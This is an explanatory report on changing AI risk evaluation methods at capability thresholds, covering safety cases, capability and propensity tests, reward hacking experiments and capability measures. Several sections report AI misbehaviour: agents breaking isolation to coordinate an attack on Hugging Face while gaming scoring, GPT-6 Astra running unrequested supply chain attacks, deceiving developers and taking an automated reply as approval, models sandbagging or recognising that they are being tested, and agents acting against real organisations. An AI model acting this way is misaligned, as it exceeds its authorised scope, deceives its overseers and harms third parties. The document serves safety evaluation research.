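# Changing AI risk evaluation methods at a capability threshold

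## What does it mean to change evaluation methods at a capability threshold?

AI risk evaluation means testing an AI model to find out whether it could cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run the tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. For large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the harms tested for are mostly catastrophic: help with a biological weapon, attacks on computer networks, or a model that acts against its developer's instructions and nobody can stop.

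For some years, most of this testing supported the simple argument that a model is safe to release if it cannot do a dangerous thing. Lawrence Chan, then at the evaluation group METR, said in an early 2025 Transformer article, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that companies were implicitly relying on low test scores in this way. The argument no longer works once a model scores high. A high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, but its developer then needs another reason to call it safe, and supporting that reason may require a different kind of test. This problem led to the proposal that evaluators use one method below a certain level of capability and a different one above it.

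### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. One example is Lab-Bench, a set of biology problems from July 2024. One of its tasks is to fix errors in written laboratory instructions. Transformer reported that by September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model had scored 75% on this task, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. When scores rise that fast, a test soon becomes saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

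A careless test can miss an ability that a model has, so evaluators use prompts, software tools or further training to bring it out fully, a process called elicitation. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, observes that even then, benchmarks often fail to establish a true upper bound on what a model can do. Success on a task proves that a model has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks it. This makes it hard to get a rule-out, a finding that a model is below a stated level of ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general could not yet provide one.

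A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, includes both capability and propensity evaluations. The model scored about as well as human experts on biological knowledge. A separate honesty test, whose result could not be inferred from the biology score, checked for answers that contradict what the model has learned.

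Measuring tendencies also requires different statistics from measuring capabilities. In the standard model of test scores, a system's chance of success depends on how far its ability exceeds the task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers that chance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends this model to tendencies by giving each task a band, with success likely only when the system's tendency falls inside it. With risk aversion, for example, a reckless model and a timid one can both fail the same task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores such traits on a scale from −3 to +3, where neither end is simply better.

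Propensity tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Chan, who had left METR by then, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when evaluators are watching, so evaluators have to guess how the models would act unobserved.

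A safeguard evaluation tests whether protective measures stop harm that the model could otherwise cause or assist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one such evaluation. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group of people acting as attackers, then tries to get past the safeguards and make the model fulfil them. For each attacker, the developer plots time spent against requests fulfilled. The developer then adjusts these curves for protections it assessed separately, such as banning accounts, and extends them into a smooth trend. The result measures how much work an attacker must do to get past the safeguards. If the safeguard involves watching the model, its effectiveness depends on monitorability, which means how reliably an observer can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

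It helps to test the same model with and without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies publish both results. Its case study found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had both high dangerous capabilities and high compliance with harmful requests, which is more alarming than either finding alone.

### Thresholds, failure mechanisms and safety cases

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer's or a law's requirements change. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), set one at the point where a model can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises experts to agree on the threshold while they design the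 test, because disagreement does far more damage at the final assessment than at the start.

A failure mechanism is the way a model causes harm. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug causes harm through error. One that gives a terrorist correct instructions for a weapon causes harm through misuse by a person. A model that breaks into its developer's servers without being asked causes harm through its own unauthorised action. A test for one of these mechanisms can miss the others entirely. For example, a model that never gets a dose wrong may still break into a server.

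Evaluators use such evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given use. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The paper sketches an example for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence comes from test reports and outside red teams.

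The sketch also has a safety margin, the distance between the capability level that triggers action and the level believed to be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues make the margin large enough to cover a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Once a model has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of deployment. If that period is a year, this figure is 10,000 times more permissive than the one in the other sketch, for disasters of roughly comparable size. Both numbers are illustrations, not standards, but the gap suggests how unsettled the acceptable level of risk is, even before the question of how to evaluate it.

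### Three things that a threshold can change

When a model crosses a threshold, company frameworks mainly require the developer to add protections. Crossing a threshold can also change the testing itself, in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A capability threshold can exempt every model below it from testing, while the rest get the full set of tests. Some laws work roughly this way, but they use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for capability.

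A capability threshold can determine how low a probability of harm the developer has to show, while the tests stay the same. Civil aviation has a similar scheme, a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity, in which worse outcomes must be rarer. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI, where the possible outcomes range from tens of deaths to humanity's loss of all control over its future. A model would face a tighter limit if its worst plausible outcome became more severe.

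A threshold can also determine which method evaluators use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this approach to misuse. The developer first tests the model on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and argues that the model is safe because it fails them. Once the model has the dangerous capabilities, its scores are no longer a reason to think it safe, so the developer must put protections in place and have a red team attack them to test whether they hold.

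Changing evaluation methods means that evaluators assess risk differently once a model reaches the capability threshold, rather than extending the same tests to more models or tightening the limit.

### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues give the fullest account of why evaluation methods might have to change. They sort the arguments for a system's safety into four kinds and illustrate them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

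An inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that the developer's restrictions would prevent the harm even if the model or its user tried to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but would not, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the word of an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as good as a human expert's.

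These arguments need different evidence. An inability argument needs capability evaluations with thorough elicitation. A trustworthiness argument needs propensity evaluations, plus some reason to think that the model will still behave well after release, when it meets opportunities to misbehave and rare inputs that the tests didn't include. A deference argument needs all of this evidence about the adviser before evaluators can rely on its opinion of any other system.

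As models grow stronger, Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and on deference once the systems are too complex for people to assess unaided. Their ratings of the arguments explain why. They rate dangerous-capability tests highly for practicality and for the strength of the evidence they can give, but "weak" for scalability, meaning how far an argument extends to very powerful systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in even one of the ten largest economies would probably have some dangerous abilities already, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit. If it did, better tests could not make the inability argument work, because the argument assumes the system lacks those abilities.

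*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Inability and control arguments both require the model's abilities to stay below some level, so both will fail once a system is sufficiently advanced. That leaves arguments about what the model would do if given the chance.

All this is a forecast, and events have tested only its first step, in one field. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, predicted in the Transformer article that inability arguments would fail over the following year. Something like that has happened in biology. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes four companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that point to safeguards instead of inability. The methods for the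 later steps are missing. Clymer and colleagues give none of their sixteen example arguments full marks on all three of practicality, strength and scalability, and *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI institute, states that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of its time.

The list is also less strictly sequential than it looks. A single safety case can combine several kinds of argument, and one model may be too weak at biology to be dangerous but still need strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. So a threshold of this sort applies to a particular hazard, and a model can cross the threshold for one hazard before it crosses the threshold for another.

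### A change of method that works: steel columns

Structural engineers routinely change methods at a threshold. A short, thick steel post loaded from above fails when the steel yields, meaning that the stress deforms it permanently. A long, thin post buckles, bowing sideways and collapsing at a much lower stress, while the steel is still elastic. Engineers therefore use the strength of the steel to calculate how much load the short post can bear, but for the long post they use stiffness and shape instead.

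The quantity that separates the cases is the slenderness ratio, λ. It is the post's effective length (its length, corrected for how the ends are held) divided by its radius of gyration, a measure of how far the material in the cross-section lies from the centre. Write E for the stiffness of the steel and S for its yield stress. MechRef's *Buckling Introduction* then gives the stress at which a post fails as follows:

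- Johnson's formula, for short posts: S − S²λ² / (4π²E)
- Euler's formula, for long posts: π²E / λ²
- The critical slenderness, where engineers change from Johnson to Euler: λ = √(2π²E / S)

For a steel with E = 200 GPa and S = 250 MPa the critical slenderness is about 126. The formulas give these results on either side of it:

| Slenderness | Johnson (MPa) | Euler (MPa) | Formula to use |
|---|---|---|---|
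| 50 | 230 | 790 | Johnson |
| 100 | 171 | 197 | Johnson |
| 126 | 125 | 125 | Either |
| 150 | 72 | 88 | Euler |
| 200 | −67 | 49 | Euler |

Using the wrong formula causes a large error far from the critical slenderness but very little near it. Euler's formula gives a stubby post a strength of 790 MPa, more than three times the stress at which the steel yields, and a builder who relied on that figure would overload the post. Johnson's formula gives a very slender post a negative strength, which is impossible, so nobody would build on it. At the critical slenderness both formulas give 125 MPa, and both results fall by about 2 MPa for each unit of slenderness. If an engineer measures a slenderness of 120 as 130 and so picks the wrong formula, the change of formula adds almost nothing to the error from the measurement.

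The division between short and long columns is a little less tidy than the table suggests. Short-column formulas lack the kind of theoretical justification that Euler's has, according to the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Analysis of Simple Columns* (1986). Engineers fit them to test data, and they choose Johnson's curve so that it meets Euler's smoothly. Posts with a slenderness below about 12 fail in another way, by crushing. The transition point also depends on which pair of formulas engineers use. A University of Michigan lecture on steel design uses a different short-column equation and a transition that works out to about 133 for the same steel. The Air Force manual also includes the tangent modulus equation, which covers both short and long columns without a transition point.

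Still, the change of formula is sound, and it is sound because three conditions hold:

1. Engineers understand the mechanism of failure on each side of the line.
2. A quantity that they can measure tells them which mechanism governs.
3. The two methods agree where they meet.

Each of these conditions is harder to satisfy for AI. Engineers learned how columns fail by breaking many of them. Evaluators have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so they must infer how one would happen from smaller failures and experiments. Those inferences are least reliable for models more capable than any yet built.

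An engineer can calculate a column's slenderness from a drawing before anyone loads it, and the column can't affect the result. Testers have to infer a model's capability from its performance, which depends on their skill at eliciting it. Clymer and colleagues add that an advanced system might deliberately perform below its ability. Slenderness and material also largely determine how a column will fail, whereas measuring what a model can do doesn't establish what it would do.

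The least familiar of the three demands is that the two methods agree at the threshold. Johnson's and Euler's formulas both give a stress, so anyone can compare their results. A capability evaluation gives a test score, while a safeguard evaluation gives something like hours of an attacker's work, and no one can say whether 60% on a biology test agrees with forty hours. Comparing them requires a common unit, and the obvious candidate is the probability of catastrophe in a safety case. Evaluators could then take one model at the threshold, assume the same protections in both analyses, and check whether the two methods estimate about the same risk. If only one method finds the risk acceptable, at least one of them is wrong, and the decision to release will depend on which side of the threshold a noisy test score happened to fall.

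## Do AI systems fail in different ways as they become more capable?

Changing evaluation methods at a threshold makes sense only if models on either side of it fail differently. A common view is that weak models cause harm by making mistakes, while strong models cause it by competently doing something nobody wanted. If so, a test designed to catch mistakes will be of little use on a strong model. But if strong models just make fewer mistakes of the same kind, evaluators can keep the old tests and make them harder.

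If one kind of failure gradually replaces another, the old tests slowly become less useful, and no particular level of capability is the right point to switch to new ones.

### Stronger agents with flawed goals

The cleanest experiment on this question is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which studied reinforcement learning agents rather than chatbots. These agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number the designer defines. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something similar that is easier to measure. An agent can then do well on the proxy while doing badly on the true goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

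Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments. They trained agents on each proxy and graded the agents on the true goal. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flawed proxies | True score fell as agents grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic with some self-driving cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
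| Government response to COVID | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game (Riverraid) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An abrupt fall occurred in one of the traffic cases. The true goal was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of the cars. The agent controlled a car that had to join a motorway from a slip road. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large agents stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. This raised the proxy score because traffic on the motorway flowed faster, but the stopped car never finished its journey, so the average journey became longer.

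The goal was equally flawed for every agent, but the small agents weren't good enough at pursuing it for the flaw to matter. As the network grew, the cause of failure changed from clumsy driving to skilful pursuit of the wrong goal. In four of the nine cases, this change was sudden.

The other five cases are a reason for caution. In the insulin simulation, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. If the true goal is to keep costs down, this is a failure, and it got worse without a sudden shift. In one version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and scored more points, so the extra capability did no harm.

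Where a change appears can also depend on how the experimenter measures capability. Another Atari proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Making the network larger did not lower the true score. Training the agent for longer did, although the proxy and true scores rose together at first. An evaluator who tracked only network size would have concluded that this proxy was safe.

Testing the proxies on weak agents would not have given much warning. In most cases the proxy and the true goal were strongly correlated, and the correlation was higher early in training than at the end. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small agent that people had checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random bad agent as stranger than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60%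 on at least one task, although some reached almost 90% on others.

These were small, specialised programs, and the researchers deliberately built in the flaws. The experiment shows that a sudden change of mechanism can happen, but not how often it happens in a language model trained on much of the internet with no single written goal.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Evidence from language models points partly the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

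error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 30 times has bias and no variance. Hägele and colleagues focus on incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is random.

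The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also held across attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer can't fully explain it. When the researchers divided a model's attempts at a question by median length, the longer attempts were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

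Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, networks of different sizes learned to imitate a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

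Incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random, can rise even when the amount of random error falls. In an invented example, a weak model has 60 units of consistent error and 40 of random error, while a strong one has 10 and 20. Incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although the strong model has less error of both kinds. The finding therefore means that when better models do fail on a long, hard task, the failure is more likely to be erratic.

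That still fits poorly with the view that, as models become more capable, mistakes give way to coherent pursuit of misaligned goals. As models grew, the consistent part of the error shrank at least as fast as the random part on the hardest questions, and much faster in the imitation experiment. On easy questions, the random part shrank faster. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. An evaluator who agreed would repeat each test many times to look for rare disasters, and would worry less about hidden plans.

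The paper notes an important exception. All its tasks had a well-defined right answer, and in the paper's view, the goal used in training did not differ meaningfully from the one the designers intended. The paper raises the concern that if the training goal is badly specified, the resulting error will come to dominate, because a more capable model gets better at everything except correcting the goal. Pan and colleagues tested that case. The two papers are compatible because a more capable model's failures on hard tasks can become more erratic when the goal is good, while extra capability can create consistent failures when the goal is bad.

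The models are also old for this field. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and the largest Qwen3 model in the size comparison had 32 billion parameters. Whether the result carries over to the systems of late 2026 depends largely on how well their developers specified the training objective.

### What frontier models did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models through hacking exercises when some of the agents (copies of a model, each working by itself over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of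 them then joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Many of these agents had exercises that the test's design had accidentally made impossible to solve, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from an effort to understand the automatic scoring. Some agents joined experiments that might have made them fail their own exercise, because the information would help the group.

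Hundreds of agents pursued a shared aim over several days and divided up the work, so the incident is hard to describe as a hot mess. But their aim was to pass the test, and a passing score is the sort of result that reinforcement learning rewards. The incident looks more like a vastly larger version of the stopped car on the slip road than like an AI system pursuing a secret goal of its own.

The incident is limited as evidence about capability. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so those on the message board were a minority. The incident was also not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show what a weaker model would have done with the same impossible exercises. A weaker model might have left Hugging Face alone,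 or it might have tried to break in and failed. METR has since called for investigations into the causes of such behaviour, and The Decoder reports that it wants them to examine, among other things, whether the behaviour emerged suddenly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to an experiment by running three OpenAI models through the same simulation. It looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the models for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and no real system was involved.

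Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

A comparison of Sol and Astra can't establish a threshold between them, because a straight line, a gentle curve and a sudden step can all pass through the same two points. GPT-5.5 adds a third point, but the shape of the curve is still unknown because nobody knows how far apart the three models are on a meaningful scale of capability. OpenAI also trained the models differently, and training can change a model's tendencies without changing its capabilities.

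The figures also combine ability with inclination. To complete an attack, a model has to start one and then succeed. Here are two invented explanations that fit AISI's numbers equally well:

- Both models start an attack in 30% of runs. Astra succeeds in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%.
- Both models succeed whenever they try. Astra tries in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

In the first case, Sol is as willing to attack as Astra, and its number is lower only because it is less capable, which a capability evaluation would detect. In the second, the models are equally skilled but Astra is more inclined to attack, which only a propensity evaluation would detect. AISI found that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than Sol, including deceiving developers with fake identities. This suggests that Astra also tried more often, but some of those activities take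 skill too.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on a different test. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation of ordinary work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks in this simulation, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

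Both results could be right. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday work and worse in a hacking exercise with loosely defined limits. If so, it is too simple to say that more capable models misbehave more, or that they misbehave less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. At a rate of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, for example, a tester would need to run about 4,800 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag.

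An accident at AISI is another reason not to attribute every difference in how models fail to capability. AISI ran a cyber test 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. These totals depend partly on how many runs each model had. Still, if models from two companies can differ this much on one task, a difference between two generations of one company's models may be due as much to training as to capability.

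The evidence suggests that more capable systems can fail in ways that weaker ones can't, particularly when their goal is flawed and they have freedom to act. They still make erratic mistakes, however, and the new failures don't appear in every setting.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers disagree about whether the abilities behind such failures appear suddenly. Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues started the debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose steeply.

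*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that much of the apparent suddenness came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only when all five digits of an answer are right, a model that improves steadily from one correct digit to four will score zero throughout. When the researchers scored arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, the same family of models improved smoothly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring methods, both harsh on near misses. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

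Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress. Wei responded to the criticism in a 2023 blog post, arguing that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that a close answer like 37 is not much use to them.

Later work partly supports both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even under smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that training a small model directly on a task makes the ability appear earlier. They used this to predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. So a jump in ability may be real and still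 be partly predictable with the right methods.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. A skill can improve smoothly while success at a task that depends on it rises sharply. The smooth curve may be more informative for studying how models learn, but which curve is more useful for assessing risk depends on whether partial success at the task would still cause some harm.

### A task with twenty steps

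Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the model has the same independent chance p of getting each step right, its chance of completing the task is p²⁰. The table also shows a shorter task, and a version in which the model can retry each failed step once.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 20 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 82% |
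| 95% | 77% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 99.8% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 99% makes it about 70 times more likely to finish a 20-step task. Most of the gain comes at the high end. Raising the rate from 80% to 81% adds about a third of a percentage point to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 15 points.

A harm that requires every step to succeed follows the 20-step column. A weapon with one missing component may not work at all, so a model that gets people most of the way to building one does little damage, and then a great deal after a small improvement. More people could also make the attempt as the success rate rises, since few criminals would bother with a method that works 1% of the time. For other harms, partial success still does damage. A fraudster who tricks half as many victims makes about half as much money, so if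 a model's skill at fraud improves smoothly, the harm should rise smoothly too.

Schaeffer's criticism isn't very reassuring, because researchers can change how they score a test but not what a real attack needs to succeed. They can still replace an all-or-nothing score with one that gives credit for each step and use it as an early warning, because per-step success starts rising while the chance of completing the attack is still close to zero.

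The example does not produce a natural threshold, though. The curve has no break, and where it steepens depends on the length of the task. For a 50% chance of finishing, a model needs a per-step success rate of about 87% on a five-step task, 97% on a 20-step task, and 99.3% on a 100-step task, so no single level of skill marks the danger point for all three. As the retry column shows, a model that learns to notice and repair its own mistakes can also raise its chance of finishing from 1% to 44% without getting any better at the individual steps on its first try.

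In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and if one of them is the bottleneck, success will mostly depend on that step. Failures aren't independent either, since a model that misunderstands a network will probably get several steps wrong. A failed step in a real attack may also alert the defenders and rule out a second try.

Even so, Astra and Sol show something like the predicted pattern. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, compares them on single tasks and on long scenarios. On single tasks, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94% in network attack, and 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws. The gap was far wider on the long scenarios, where Astra scored 59% and Sol 27%. The scenarios can't simply be chains of those tasks, or Astra would have finished nearly all of them. Astra scored only 52% on evasion, about the same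 as Sol, so evasion may be part of the difficulty.

A slight improvement in the same skill is enough to change the likely outcome from a botched attack to a completed one, without any new failure mechanism inside the model. An inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it can't complete such an attack, then no longer works.

### When a test stops working

Within about one generation, models went from never solving AISI's hardest hacking test to solving it in every completed run. The institute spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity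 simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

The jump is probably less sharp than it looks. The test was all-or-nothing, so a zero doesn't show how close Sol came. Eleven successes out of eleven are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 76%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the models: a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, the network had no human defenders, and one standard Windows protection was off.

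AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses and design experiments to test them, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models may have started working this way because they were more capable. But the earlier ranges had planted attack paths, so models had less need to do research there. Because both the models and the ranges changed, it's difficult to know which caused the new behaviour.

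Zero Energy failed visibly, since everyone could see the scores go from zero to full marks. In a May 2026 essay, Lun Wang argued that evaluations break silently when models enter a new capability regime. The test still runs and produces a score, but the score no longer means what it did for earlier models. The traffic experiment is a small example. The proxy score kept rising as the agents grew, even after they stopped merging, so an evaluator who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

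Wang admits that nobody knows of a quantity that marks the change, so AI evaluation still has no counterpart to a steel column's slenderness ratio. Pan and colleagues found their transitions by plotting the true score against network size. This worked because they had written down the true goal and could grade every agent against it, which nobody has done for a general-purpose model.

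## How can the threshold be measured and placed?

Engineers use a steel column's slenderness to decide which method to assess it with. Evaluators have several candidates for a similar quantity for AI models, but they haven't agreed on which to use. They would also need to agree on the value at which the method should change. For example, they could all choose to measure training compute and still disagree about how much of it is dangerous.

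| Measure | How evaluators get it | When they know it | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the arithmetic operations in training | Before training starts | General ability, roughly |
| Perplexity | Score the model's predictions of unseen text | During the first stage of training | General ability before later training |
| Benchmark score | Grade the model on a fixed set of tasks | Once a version of the model can attempt the tasks | General ability, or one skill |
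| Time horizon | Compare the model's successes with the time people need | As for benchmarks | Ability on long tasks |
| Written description | Ask experts whether test results fit the wording | After dangerous-capability tests | One dangerous ability |
| Estimated harm | Multiply attempts, success rate and damage | After those tests and a decision about who gets access | The routes to harm that the estimate includes |

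### Training compute

A common estimate of an ordinary language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is one reason some laws use compute thresholds.

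Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each computing operation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models. Post-training follows the initial training on text, and reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

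Compute is even less informative about how a model would fail. Two developers could use the same amount of compute, with one rewarding good work and the other rewarding anything that passes an automatic check. The second would be more likely to get a model that cheats.

### Benchmark scores and time horizons

Benchmarks measure performance directly, so using them would avoid the GPT-5 mistake. Their main weakness is saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the index keeps working as long as some of its benchmarks remain hard, and that Epoch can add new ones. The score still depends on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different selection, so its scores aren't directly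 comparable with Epoch's.

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its scale. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In a simple version of the calculation, a model with horizon h has this chance of completing a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

With a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon therefore depends on how much reliability the evaluator requires. At 80% reliability, this model's horizon is only half an hour.

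Time horizon is somewhat relevant to failure mechanisms, because a model that can work alone for hours has more opportunities to do something nobody asked for. But it counts only successes at assigned tasks, so a model that stays within its instructions can have the same horizon as one that attacks another company along the way. Anterola and colleagues write that the measure was also running out of hard tasks by May 2026, and they prefer the ECI for that reason.

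### Perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which developers can measure long before a model is finished. He also argues that limits on development should be based partly on perplexity.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, the developer uses text that the model hasn't seen and notes the probability q that it gave to each token that came next. Over n tokens:

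log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

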